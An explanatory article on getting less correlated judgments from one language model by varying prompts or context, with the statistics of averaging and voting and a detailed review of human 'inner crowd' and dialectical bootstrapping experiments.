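# Getting less correlated judgments from one language model by changing its prompt or context

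## Why a second judgment helps only when its errors differ from the first

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next word, based on the text so far, and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a different answer each time, including when people use the model to mark exams, review papers or forecast events. When human judges are unreliable, people usually ask several and take the average or the majority. Anyone can easily do the same with a single model by asking it repeatedly. How much that helps depends on whether the answers are wrong on the same cases.

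In June 2026, 435 applicants to engineering programmes in Belgium sat a geometry exam on paper. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mark every script four times, out of 40 points, and compared the results with the human examiners' marks. Any two runs differed by 0.58 points on average, but each run was between 1.88 and 2.01 points from the human marks. The average of all four runs was 1.87 points away, so averaging barely narrowed the gap. Some of the remaining gap is due to human error, since an audit of the largest discrepancies found examiners who had clicked the wrong box and given full credit for a blank answer.

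The prompt is the text, and here also the image, that a user gives the model. It contains the student's answer, the marking criteria and the instructions. The context is everything the model has available while it writes, including the prompt, any earlier conversation and the words it has already produced. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the program picks each word. At zero it takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often. A persona is a character, such as a strict examiner, that the prompt describes and tells the model to answer as.

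Resampling means asking again with the same prompt and relying only on the random draw for variety. Temperature is the main source of that variety. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, also lists differences in what a search tool retrieves and small irregularities in the computation, which operators generally cannot switch off.

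### Bias, noise and error correlation

A judgment here means one answer to one question, whether a number, a probability, a label, a verdict or a review. Its error consists of bias, which recurs in every judgment, and noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. A 2021 book about human judgment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors popularized these terms. In the geometry exam, the 0.58-point difference between runs came from noise.

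Repeating a judgment can make a biased judge look reliable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1000. Compared with the human marks, the most lenient model was 30 points too generous on average and the harshest was 189 points too severe. Differences between repeats made up only 7.8% of the total variance in the marks. Differences in overall severity between models made up 16.7%, and differences in how each model marked particular essays, beyond its overall severity, made up another 14.3%. Averaging the repeats made each model's marks more stable without correcting its bias. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Noise is easier to see in yes/no verdicts because it reverses some of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges at temperature 1 reversed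 13.6% of their verdicts on a rerun.

Error correlation (ρ) measures how much two judgments are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 1 when the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 when knowing one error doesn't help predict the other.

These quantities fix what an average can achieve. Take n judgments of equal quality on each of many questions. Let b be the average error over all questions, σ² the variance of the errors around b, and ρ the correlation between two judgments of the same question once b is subtracted. The average of the n judgments then has an error of b plus the mean of n deviations. The variance of the sum of those deviations contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² and adding the squared bias gives

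mean squared error of the average = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

As n grows, the second term approaches ρσ², which is zero when ρ is zero. If ρ is positive, adding more judgments cannot reduce the total error below b² + ρσ².

The same formula yields an exchange rate. Independent judgments would leave a variance of σ²/n. Setting the correlated variance equal to that of some smaller number of independent judgments gives the effective number of judgments:

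effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) takes this expression from survey statistics, where it corrects for people from one household resembling each other more than strangers do. Its value can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten independent judgments, and the tenth judgment adds only about a quarter of an independent one, while the hundredth adds less than a hundredth. At 0.5, the limit is two. Measured correlations for language models tend to be high. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine different judge models were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

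The published figures for the geometry exam allow a rough calculation. The model's typical error against the human marks was 2.49 points, or 6.2 when squared. Its average severity of 1.1 points accounts for 1.2 of that, and the scatter between runs implies a noise variance of about 0.65. The remaining 4.3 or so is error that recurred on the same scripts in every run, which puts ρ near 0.87. Averaging infinitely many runs would remove only the 0.65, reducing the typical error from 2.49 to about 2.36.

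A general bias can be corrected simply by measuring it and subtracting it. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to correct each model's average offset, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. The large remaining error was specific to each essay, so a constant correction cannot remove it.

### What disagreement is worth

For any single question, the error of an average has an exact relation to the disagreement among its members. Write y for the truth, xᵢ for each judgment and x̄ for their average. Each error xᵢ − y splits into (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y). Square this and average over the judgments. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and what remains rearranges to

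(x̄ − y)² = mean of (xᵢ − y)² − mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Suppose two forecasts give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. Their spread around the average forecast of 0.75 is 0.0225. The average forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1994, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too.

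Since spread is never negative, the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, though the best member alone may still have a smaller error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this guarantee holds only for squared error and the ordinary mean. They derive counterparts for some other measures of error, including the logarithmic scores common in forecasting, each with its own way of combining judgments. No such guarantee exists for answers that are simply right or wrong, and whether disagreement helps then depends on what the right answer is.

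When error is measured as distance from the truth, averaging two estimates gives a smaller error than their mean error only if the estimates bracket the truth, meaning they fall on opposite sides of it. Larrick and Soll (2006) coined the term in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* and found that people commonly overlook the benefit of bracketing. If the true value is 50, estimates of 40 and 70 miss by 10 and 20, but their average, 55, misses by only 5. Estimates of 40 and 45 are both too low. They miss by 10 and 5, and their average misses by 7.5, the mean of the two errors, so the second estimate alone would have been better.

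### When a worse second judgment still helps

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt or context between one judgment and the next. It may lower the error correlation, but it may also make the second judgment worse, so the calculation has to include both effects. Suppose two judgments are averaged, and the first has a root-mean-square error of 10, or a mean squared error of 100. The correlation in this example is between total errors, including any shared bias.

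| Second judgment | Mean squared error of the two | Spread | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error 10, correlation 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Typical error 10, correlation 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Typical error 14, correlation 0.5 | 148 | 39 | 109 |

The last row has the most disagreement and the worst result. Its second judgment differs more from the first largely because it is further from the truth, and the extra disagreement does not offset the extra error. Wood and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ensembles in general, that diversity is one side of a trade-off and maximising it for its own sake is a mistake.

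The break-even point follows directly. Let r be the typical error of the second judgment divided by that of the first. The average of the two has a mean squared error of 100(1 + r² + 2ρr)/4. This is below 100, the error of the first judgment alone, when

r² + 2ρr < 3

When the errors of the two judgments have a correlation of 0.9, the second judgment helps only if its typical error is below about 10.5. The limit rises to 13.0 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 17.3 at zero. A clearly less accurate second judgment can therefore still help if its errors differ from the first's, but a near-copy of the first must be almost as accurate as the first to help.

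A perturbation adds something only if it beats resampling, because the same two requests could have been used to run the original prompt twice. This is a harder test than beating a single judgment. Let r be the perturbed judgment's typical error divided by the first judgment's, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If the errors of two resampled answers correlate at ρ₀, averaging the perturbed judgment with the first beats averaging two resampled answers when r² + 2ρr < 1 + 2ρ₀. For example, if the first judgment's typical error is 10, ρ is 0.5 and ρ₀ is 0.9, the perturbed judgment's typical error must be below about 12.5 to beat resampling, compared with about 13.0 to beat a single judgment.

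### Why answers from one prompt are wrong together

When someone resends a prompt in a new session, the model starts from the same text and makes new random draws, with nothing carried over from the first answer. The two answers are therefore independent given the question, so it seems odd that their errors correlate at all.

The correlation appears across questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a test, and a 10% chance for each question in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 50%. When the model answers a randomly chosen question twice and the first answer is right, the question is probably from the easy half, and the second answer has an 82% chance of being right. The correlation between the two answers is 0.64, so even a thousand answers per question are equivalent to fewer than 1.6 independent ones. If we already know the question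 is easy, the first answer doesn't help predict the second, which has a 90% chance of being right either way.

Bay and Yearick checked this on stored answers from a small Llama model, which had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. With the problem held fixed, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. Pooled over all problems, it was 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure, in which attempts at a problem are independent draws that share the model's competence on that problem.

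A model's tendency on a given question and prompt is the average of the numbers it would give, or the label it would give most often. Resampled answers scatter around this tendency, so averaging many of them estimates it precisely, but the gap between the tendency and the truth remains. The average square of that gap is b² + ρσ², the floor in the formula.

A drop in correlation is therefore weak evidence of improvement. If a model has no overall bias, a recurring error with a variance of 90, and sampling noise with a variance of 10, two resampled answers correlate at 0.9 and their average has a mean squared error of 95, as in the first row of the table. Raising the temperature until the noise variance also reaches 90 lowers the correlation to 0.5 but increases the mean squared error of the average to 135. The recurring error still contributes 90, and averaging two answers only halves the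 noise variance, which adds 45.

Sunkavalli's essay data are consistent with this. In the eleven models tested at both settings, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 produced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, but changed the average mark by at most 9 points out of 1000. A perturbation lowers the floor only if it shifts the tendency itself, by different amounts on different questions, without pushing it further from the truth than the break-even condition allows.

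### What a vote converges on

People can average numbers, but for labels and exact answers they usually take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version, self-consistency. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same question, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. The idea is that correct reasoning tends to arrive at one answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

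Voting works very well when mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong ones come up 20% each, a single draw is usually wrong, but a large vote is almost always right. If one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, the right one 30% and another wrong one 20%, a single draw is right 30% of the time, a vote of 51 draws about 5% of the time, and a vote of thousands almost never. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequencies approach the model's own probabilities as draws are added, so the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct.

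On Bay and Yearick's 500 mathematics problems, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first 64 attempts. Yet at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, so for almost half the problems the model produced the right answer but voting did not select it.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small older models on 198 graduate-level science questions and measured how voting affected each question. A vote over 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of the questions for one model and on 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because many questions lost a little while a few gained a lot, up to 70 percentage points. A rise in average accuracy can hide these losses, which matter to anyone who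 has only one question to settle.

### Ways to change the prompt or the context

Five kinds of perturbation have attracted most of the attention. For a model that marks exams, they might look like this:

- A persona prompt tells the model to mark as a strict examiner, or as a teacher who knows the class.
- Reframing puts the same question another way, for instance by asking how many points to deduct, or by having the model solve the problem with a second method first.
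- A fresh context is a new session that contains none of the earlier conversation.
- Blinding removes a specific piece of information, such as the student's name or a colleague's mark.
- Self-critique asks the model to find faults in the mark it has just given, and usually to revise it.

A fresh context is a perturbation only if it leaves out an earlier conversation. Schaus and Ronval sent every exam answer in a separate call with no history, so all four of their runs already had fresh contexts, and the errors still recurred. Self-critique puts the first judgment into the context of the second, so the two are not independent even on a single question. The model may stay close to its first judgment or overreact to it.

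## The human experiments: guessing twice and arguing against the first guess

People, like language models, often answer differently when asked the same question again. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether the average of a person's two guesses is closer to the truth than either guess alone. When psychologists treat several estimates from one person like estimates from several people, they call these estimates an inner crowd.

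Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions over the internet. Every answer was a percentage, and the correct answers ranged from 6.3 (the area of the United States as a percentage of the area of the Pacific Ocean) to 72.4 (the percentage of the world's telephone lines in China, the United States or the European Union). When the participants finished, the researchers unexpectedly asked 255 of them for a second, different guess at each question. The other 173 made their second guesses three weeks later, also without advance notice.

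Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, recomputed the results from the original data. Among people who guessed again at once, the mean squared error was 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average of the two. Among people who waited three weeks, the figures were 542, 610 and 447. Averaging therefore cut the mean squared error of the first guess by about 8% in the immediate group and 18% in the delayed group. The root mean squared error fell from 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points in the immediate group and from 23.3 to 21.1 in the delayed group.

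Vul and Pashler estimated that averaging a person's first guess with a second one made immediately gave about a tenth of the gain from averaging it with someone else's guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, that share rose to about a third.

In both groups the second guesses were worse than the first. Participants at home could have looked up the answers between rounds, but that should have made their second guesses better. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy somewhat, although replacing the first with the second would have reduced it.

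### Why waiting might make two guesses more independent

Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guess. If the first guess contained everything the person knew about the question, and the second were a copy of it with random error added, averaging the two would bring half of that error into the answer and make it worse than the first guess. Vul and Pashler concluded that people hold a range of plausible values in memory, some more probable than others, rather than a single best answer, and that each guess is a draw from that range.

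On this account, two guesses made in quick succession are not fully independent. Someone who has just answered 25% still remembers the number and the reasons for it, so the second guess tends to be close to the first. Three weeks later, the person has probably forgotten both. Vul and Pashler therefore predicted that a delay would increase the benefit of averaging "by increasing the independence of guesses", and the delayed group did gain more. Also consistent with this account, people who could hold less in working memory gained more from guessing twice in a 2010 experiment by Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin.

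A larger difference between the two guesses would not have been enough to support this account, because people might answer more erratically after three weeks, much as a model does at a higher temperature. Each guess would then be less accurate. But in Vul and Pashler's experiment, single guesses in the delayed group were about as accurate as those in the immediate group.

We can solve the formula for the average of two judgments to get the error correlation, which is 0.71 in the immediate group and 0.55 in the delayed group. These correlations are between total errors, so they include any bias the participants shared.

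### What held up in the replication

By 2014 several researchers had repeated the immediate version of the experiment, with mixed results. Hourihan and Benjamin, with 170 participants, found that the average of the two guesses had a squared error of 484, compared with 502 for the first guess alone. In an unpublished attempt with 201 people, Sachin Banker and John McCoy found a difference too small to rule out chance, 452 compared with 463. Steegen and colleagues knew of no attempt to repeat the three-week version.

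They ran both versions at the University of Leuven and registered their analysis plan before collecting data. From the earlier results, they calculated that they needed at least 439 people in the immediate condition to have a 95% chance of detecting the gain over the first guess. The immediate condition had 471 students and the delayed condition had 140. They asked the same eight questions, translated into Dutch, and updated the answers. For example, the share of telephone lines had dropped to 54.8%.

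| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Spread | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 89 | 0.71 |
| Original, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 129 | 0.55 |
| Replication, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 61 | 0.80 |
| Replication, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 86 | 0.69 |

The first three columns of figures are mean squared errors. The spread and the correlation follow from them by arithmetic.

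The main finding held, with the average of the two guesses more accurate than either guess in both conditions. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced squared error by 8% in the immediate condition, the same as in the original, and by 10% in the delayed condition, down from 18% in the original. Steegen and colleagues also report standardised effects, which divide the average gain by how much the gain varies from person to person. For the gain over the first guess, these were 0.40 in the immediate condition (0.28 in the original) and 0.34 in the delayed condition (0.47 in the original).

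The evidence that waiting helps was weaker. Averaging improved on the first guess by 50 after three weeks and by 48 without a delay, and the data were about 13 times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it did. Waiting did help when Steegen and colleagues compared the average with the second guess, where the gain was 121 after the delay and 73 without it. But they had not planned that comparison, and in Vul and Pashler's data, waiting clearly increased the gain over the first guess but not clearly the gain over the second. Steegen and colleagues called the evidence on delay mixed.

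The table suggests that the two comparisons disagree because the delay made the second guess less accurate relative to the first in the replication but not in the original experiment. The gain over the first guess equals the spread minus half the amount by which the second guess's squared error exceeds the first's. In the replication, waiting raised the spread from 61 to 86, but the second guess's excess error also rose, from 26 to 72. Half of that rise cancelled nearly all of the additional spread. In the original experiment, the spread rose by 40 and the excess error did not rise, so the whole increase in spread added to the gain.

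Both experiments are therefore consistent with waiting making a person's errors less correlated, but they differ on whether the later guess is also less accurate. The size of the drop in correlation is uncertain because each estimate comes from comparing different groups of people. In Leuven, the students in the delayed condition came from another course, were almost three years older on average and gave better first guesses. Of the 231 who started, 60 did not return for the second session. With only eight questions, one or two unusual ones could also affect the totals.

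FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the original experiment as successfully replicated. That is a fair description of the gain from averaging two guesses, but it overstates the evidence that waiting between them helps.

### A million guesses at a casino

Much larger samples come from outside the laboratory. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess the number of small objects in a transparent container near the entrance, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Visitors could enter more than once. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million entries. In each year about 60,000 people guessed at least twice, some at a single sitting and others weeks apart. Because people tend to misjudge large quantities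 by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, the analysis uses the logarithm of the ratio of each guess to the true number.

When someone entered two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8. It fell to about 0.5 when the guesses were several weeks apart. The errors had the same correlation as the guesses, because everyone in a given year was guessing the same number. The proportion of pairs with the true number between the two guesses rose from about 15% to more than 25%. The average of two simultaneous guesses had a squared error 16% to 18% below the mean squared error of the two. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%.

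This measure compares the average with both guesses rather than just the first, so a poor second guess does not make waiting look worse in the way it did in Leuven. The gain, calculated in roughly the same way, also rises with the delay in both laboratory experiments, from 15% to 22% in the original and from 10% to 16% in the replication.

Van Dolder and van den Assem advise some caution because the casino's visitors chose when to guess again, and people who came back after a month may differ from those who filled in several entries at once. Visitors could also talk to one another between guesses. Still, the pattern was similar in three separate years, and the correlation fell steadily as the interval grew. The researchers estimate that the part of the shared error that depends on time halves about every eight days, so most of it takes several weeks to disappear.

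Forgetting does not remove all of the correlation. Van Dolder and van den Assem measured an inner crowd by the number of different people whose averaged guesses would be equally accurate. Five guesses from one person were equivalent to 1.4 to 1.7 people, and ten were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.0. Part of this benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better than earlier ones. When they shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove that effect, even an unlimited number of guesses from one person matched only about one and a half people. Waiting as long as necessary between guesses raised the limit to between 1.75 and 2.

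This limit exists because one person's guesses share part of their error, as do a language model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Each visitor had a personal tendency to guess too high or too low, and the variance of these tendencies was about twice the variance of the noise in a person's repeated guesses. Two thirds of the variance therefore recurs in each of a person's guesses, so the correlation between that person's errors around the crowd's average is about 0.67. The effective number of judgments from one person cannot exceed 1/0.67, or about 1.5, which agrees with the measured limit.

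Other people's guesses cancel those personal tendencies but not an error that everyone shares. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses by visitors was 86% too high.

Results are less clear for matching unfamiliar faces across photographs. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) found that combining one observer's repeated decisions improved accuracy. A longer delay lowered the correlation between the second and third rounds from 0.75 to 0.68, but it did not significantly change how either round correlated with the first. The benefit of combining was one or two percentage points larger with the longer delay, a difference that chance could explain.

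### Assuming that the first estimate is wrong

Waiting three weeks is rarely practical. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) looked for a way to make a second estimate differ usefully from the first without a delay. In their method, dialectical bootstrapping, a person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, looks for reasons why, makes a second estimate and averages the two.

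The participants were 101 students at the University of Basel. They estimated the years of 40 historical events, ten from each century between the 16th and the 19th, without knowing that they would have to do so twice. Then 50 of them, with their first estimates still in front of them, received an instruction in four steps:

1. Assume that the first estimate is off the mark.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could have been wrong.
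3. Decide what these reasons imply, and in particular whether the first estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

The other 51 students formed the control group. They simply estimated the dates again, without seeing their earlier answers.

For each event, Herzog and Hertwig calculated the percentage by which averaging the two estimates reduced the error of the first. They took each student's median over the 40 events and averaged these medians across students, using a method that limits the influence of extreme cases. They also averaged each first estimate in the dialectical group with other students' first estimates, to show how much a second person would have reduced the error.

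| Averaged with the first estimate | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Pairs that bracketed the true year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated estimate | 0.3% | 0.0 to 0.8 | 7.9% |
| The same person's dialectical estimate | 4.1% | 2.0 to 6.4 | 13.6% |
| Another person's estimate | 7.1% | 5.0 to 9.4 | 17.6% |

Averaging with the dialectical estimate thus improved accuracy a little over half as much as averaging with another person's estimate would have, though that fraction is uncertain. The difference between the last two rows, calculated student by student, was 3.4 percentage points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 6.2. With the dialectical method, 36 of the 50 students gained accuracy, 12 lost some and two stayed the same.

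The control group's 0.3% gain is not comparable to the 8% that Vul and Pashler's participants gained by guessing again at once. The 0.3% is a median reduction in absolute error, while the 8% is a reduction in mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. Vul and Pashler also required the second guess to differ from the first.

### Why the second estimate may be worse and still help

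To explain the result, Herzog and Hertwig assume that someone who answers the same question twice draws on roughly the same facts both times, so any error from those facts recurs. Looking for reasons against the first estimate brings other facts to mind, and an estimate that uses them should have a partly different error.

Herzog and Hertwig took the idea from research on overconfidence, where psychologists had long asked people to consider why their judgment might be wrong. In one example, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained Oscar Wilde's year of birth. Their ranges were better centred on the truth when they named the earliest plausible year and then the latest than when they gave both in one step. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, who ran those experiments, suggested that separate questions lead people to search their knowledge twice. Herzog and Hertwig's instruction is meant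 to prompt the same second search, starting from a single estimate.

Other knowledge is useful only if it is also plausible, because a wild second estimate can make the average worse than the first estimate. If the first estimate is e years too late and the second is s years too late, with s negative if the second is too early, their average is off by (e + s)/2. This is smaller than e in size when s lies between −3e and e. The second estimate must therefore be closer to the truth than the first if both are on the same side of it, but may be almost three times as far away if they are on opposite sides. These limits are the two extremes of the break-even condition for a whole set of questions, where the maximum ratio of second to first error is 1 when the errors correlate perfectly and 3 when they are exact opposites.

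For example, a student asked when the English East India Company was founded might think of British rule in India and answer 1660, which is 60 years too late. Looking for reasons this might be wrong, the student remembers that Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, decides that 1660 was too late, and answers 1500. The new estimate is worse than the first, because it is off by 100 years. But the two estimates fall on either side of the correct date, 1600, and their average, 1580, is off by only 20 years.

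Another student also starts with 1660 but then recalls that the company was most powerful in the 18th century, and changes the estimate to 1700. This estimate is also off by 100 years, but it errs in the same direction as the first guess. The average, 1680, is off by 80 years, so the student would have done better to keep the original answer.

| Second estimate, after a first estimate of 1660 | Its error | Average | Error of the average |
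|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 100 years late | 1680 | 80 years |
| 1640 | 40 years late | 1650 | 50 years |
| 1500 | 100 years early | 1580 | 20 years |
| 1420 | 180 years early | 1540 | 60 years |

The last row is the break-even point, where the second estimate is three times as far from the truth as the first. Overshooting this far is not rare. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) had 285 people estimate properties of animals twice, such as their lifespan or brain weight. In about 71% of the pairs that bracketed the truth, the average was closer than the first estimate. In the other 29%, the second estimate was so far off that the first alone was better.

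The range of helpful second estimates is four times as wide as the error of the first estimate, so it shrinks as the first estimate improves. The range is 240 years for a student who is 60 years off, but only 20 years for one who is five years off. Arguing against an estimate is therefore riskier when the estimate is already good, and people usually don't know whether theirs is.

In the Basel experiment, the dialectical estimates were on average 4.5 years closer to the true dates than the first ones, although the interval, from −1.0 to 10.4, includes zero. Bracketing cannot explain the whole gain. A student whose median reduction in error was positive must have gained on at least half of the 40 events, yet only about one pair in seven bracketed the true year. On many of the remaining events, the second estimate must have stayed on the same side of the truth and moved closer to it. Students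 who searched for reasons seem to have recognized fairly often whether their first estimate was too early or too late.

### What else differed between the two groups

Besides the four-step instruction, the dialectical group and the control group differed in their incentives. Both groups had a chance to win an iPod that depended on the accuracy of their estimates. For the dialectical group, only the better of the two estimates counted for each event, so a bold second estimate carried no risk. For the control group, the experimenters picked one of the two at random. To test whether this mattered, Herzog and Hertwig ran another control group of 50 people under the dialectical group's rule. Its gain was 0.7%, still far below the dialectical group's 4.1%, so the difference in incentives does not account for the result.

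The dialectical group also saw their first estimates while making the second, but the control group did not. Gomilsek and colleagues point out that the original design therefore cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing the first estimate. Seeing it might help people who are trying to depart from it, but might pull the second estimate towards the first when people are merely estimating again. If so, Herzog and Hertwig gave each group the conditions that suited it best, and the comparison is still fair to both methods.

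Finally, the instruction pushed people to change their answers, while the control group was free to repeat theirs. Averaging two identical estimates does not improve accuracy, and White and Antonakis (2013) argue in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* that the dialectical group's advantage depends on how the measure treats such repeats.

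## What the human effect depends on: a measurement dispute and later instructions

In the Basel experiment, averaging their two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1% for students who argued against their first estimates and by 0.3% for students who simply estimated again. White and Antonakis reanalysed the same answers and found equal gains in both groups. Both teams calculated correctly, but their results differ because one took the median of the changes and the other took the change in the median.

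### Two measures of the same gain

Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median of 40 percentage changes in error. White and Antonakis instead compared the median size of each student's 40 first errors with the median size of the 40 errors after averaging.

The order of these steps can reverse the result when medians are used. Suppose a student's first estimates of three dates are off by 10, 100 and 200 years, and the averaged estimates are off by 5, 110 and 190. The median change is an improvement of 5 years, but the median error rises from 100 to 110. The order would not matter with means, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means. Both teams used medians because a few wildly wrong dates would dominate a mean.

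| | Argued against the first estimate | Estimated again |
|---|---|---|
| Second estimate identical to the first | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| Students whose median change was exactly zero | 2 of 50 | 29 of 51 |
| Median of the changes | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Change in the median error | 5.1 years | 5.1 years |

The figures in the third row differ slightly from the published 4.1% and 0.3%, probably because Herzog and Hertwig limited the influence of students with extreme results, but White and Antonakis did not.

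Repeated answers explain much of the disagreement. If a student repeats 8 of the 40 dates, improves 19 and worsens 13, the median change is zero, however large the improvements are. A student who changes all 40, improving 21 and worsening 19, gets a positive median change, even though a smaller share of this student's changes helped. White and Antonakis suggest that people may sense when they cannot improve an answer and leave it alone unless told to change it.

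They also tried three other measures. Every measure that took the median of the changes favoured the dialectical group, including one measured in years (7.4 against 1.3), so the use of percentages was not the cause. Neither measure that compared two medians showed a significant difference between the groups.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage of their instruction depends on the measure and that averaging two estimates helps without any special instruction. But they saw no reason to choose a measure unrelated to repeated answers. People's reluctance to change their minds is a real obstacle to getting a second opinion from them, and the instruction was meant to overcome it.

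That is a reasonable defence, since averaging two identical answers gains nothing. But the median change depends heavily on whether more than half of the answers improved and hardly at all on how much the others gained or lost, so it cannot show that the instruction reduced the total error.

### A second experiment, measured with means

Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, avoided most of this problem by using each person's mean absolute error. They asked 285 Basel students 20 questions whose answers were percentages, including the eight from Vul and Pashler. One group estimated twice without special instructions. A second group argued against its first estimates, as in the 2009 study. A third group did the same, but also had to think of reasons why their initial idea might be wrong before entering a first estimate. All the students then saw their two estimates and gave a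 final answer.

| Group | First estimate | Second estimate | Average of the two | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated again | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Argued after the first estimate | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Argued before and after | 17.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 17.2 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points. Averaging reduced the error of the first estimate by about 1.9% in the two groups that argued and had almost no effect in the other group. The difference between these reductions was 2.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.1. The instruction therefore probably helps, but only a little.

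The experiment also addresses an objection to the 2009 design, in which only the dialectical group saw its first estimates. Herzog and Hertwig had another 100 people estimate twice without the dialectical instruction and showed half of them their first estimates. That half bracketed the truth on 14% of questions, compared with 17% for the other half. In the main experiment, the rate was about 22% with the dialectical instruction and 14% without it, so seeing the first estimate cannot account for the increase.

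Arguing before giving any estimate reduced error roughly four times as much as averaging did. The first estimates of the group that argued first were 1.6 points closer to the truth than those of the other groups, a reduction in error of about 8%.

### Combining two answers or choosing one

In the groups that argued, 62% of the students usually gave a final answer between their two estimates, compared with 41% of those who simply estimated again. People also weighted their estimates more equally when the two were further apart, as if to avoid a large mistake. The instruction still had an effect after Herzog and Hertwig allowed for that distance. But only 4% to 11% of students, depending on the group, weighted the two estimates about equally on most questions.

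The others did not gain from using their own judgment. Herzog and Hertwig found that only 42% of the students did better than they would have by averaging on the questions where they picked one of their two estimates or gave a number outside the range of the two. In all three groups, the final answers were slightly less accurate than a mechanical average.

Choosing one set of estimates can work better than averaging two when one set is clearly more accurate, the two seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth, and the person can tell which is better. Estimates of how long a project will take are an example, because first estimates are notoriously optimistic and revised ones are usually better. In the Basel data, the two sets were too similar in accuracy for choosing to be the better strategy. Herzog and Hertwig calculated that a typical student who had argued against the first estimates could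 not have beaten averaging even by always choosing the better set. A typical student who had merely estimated again would have needed to identify the better set between 60% and 80% of the time to do so.

### Answering as a friend who disagrees

Other researchers have looked for instructions that move the second estimate further from the first. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022), Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić asked people to make the second estimate as a friend they often disagree with would. Across five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more with this instruction than with a plain second guess. Imagining a friend who usually agrees with them did not give this advantage.

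The instruction made estimates less accurate when the true answer was near the end of the scale. In Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić give the example of the percentage of American adults who own a cell phone, which was 95%. If someone first guesses 90%, an imagined friend who disagrees has little room to guess higher. If the friend says 50%, the average of the two guesses is 70%, and the error grows from 5 points to 25.

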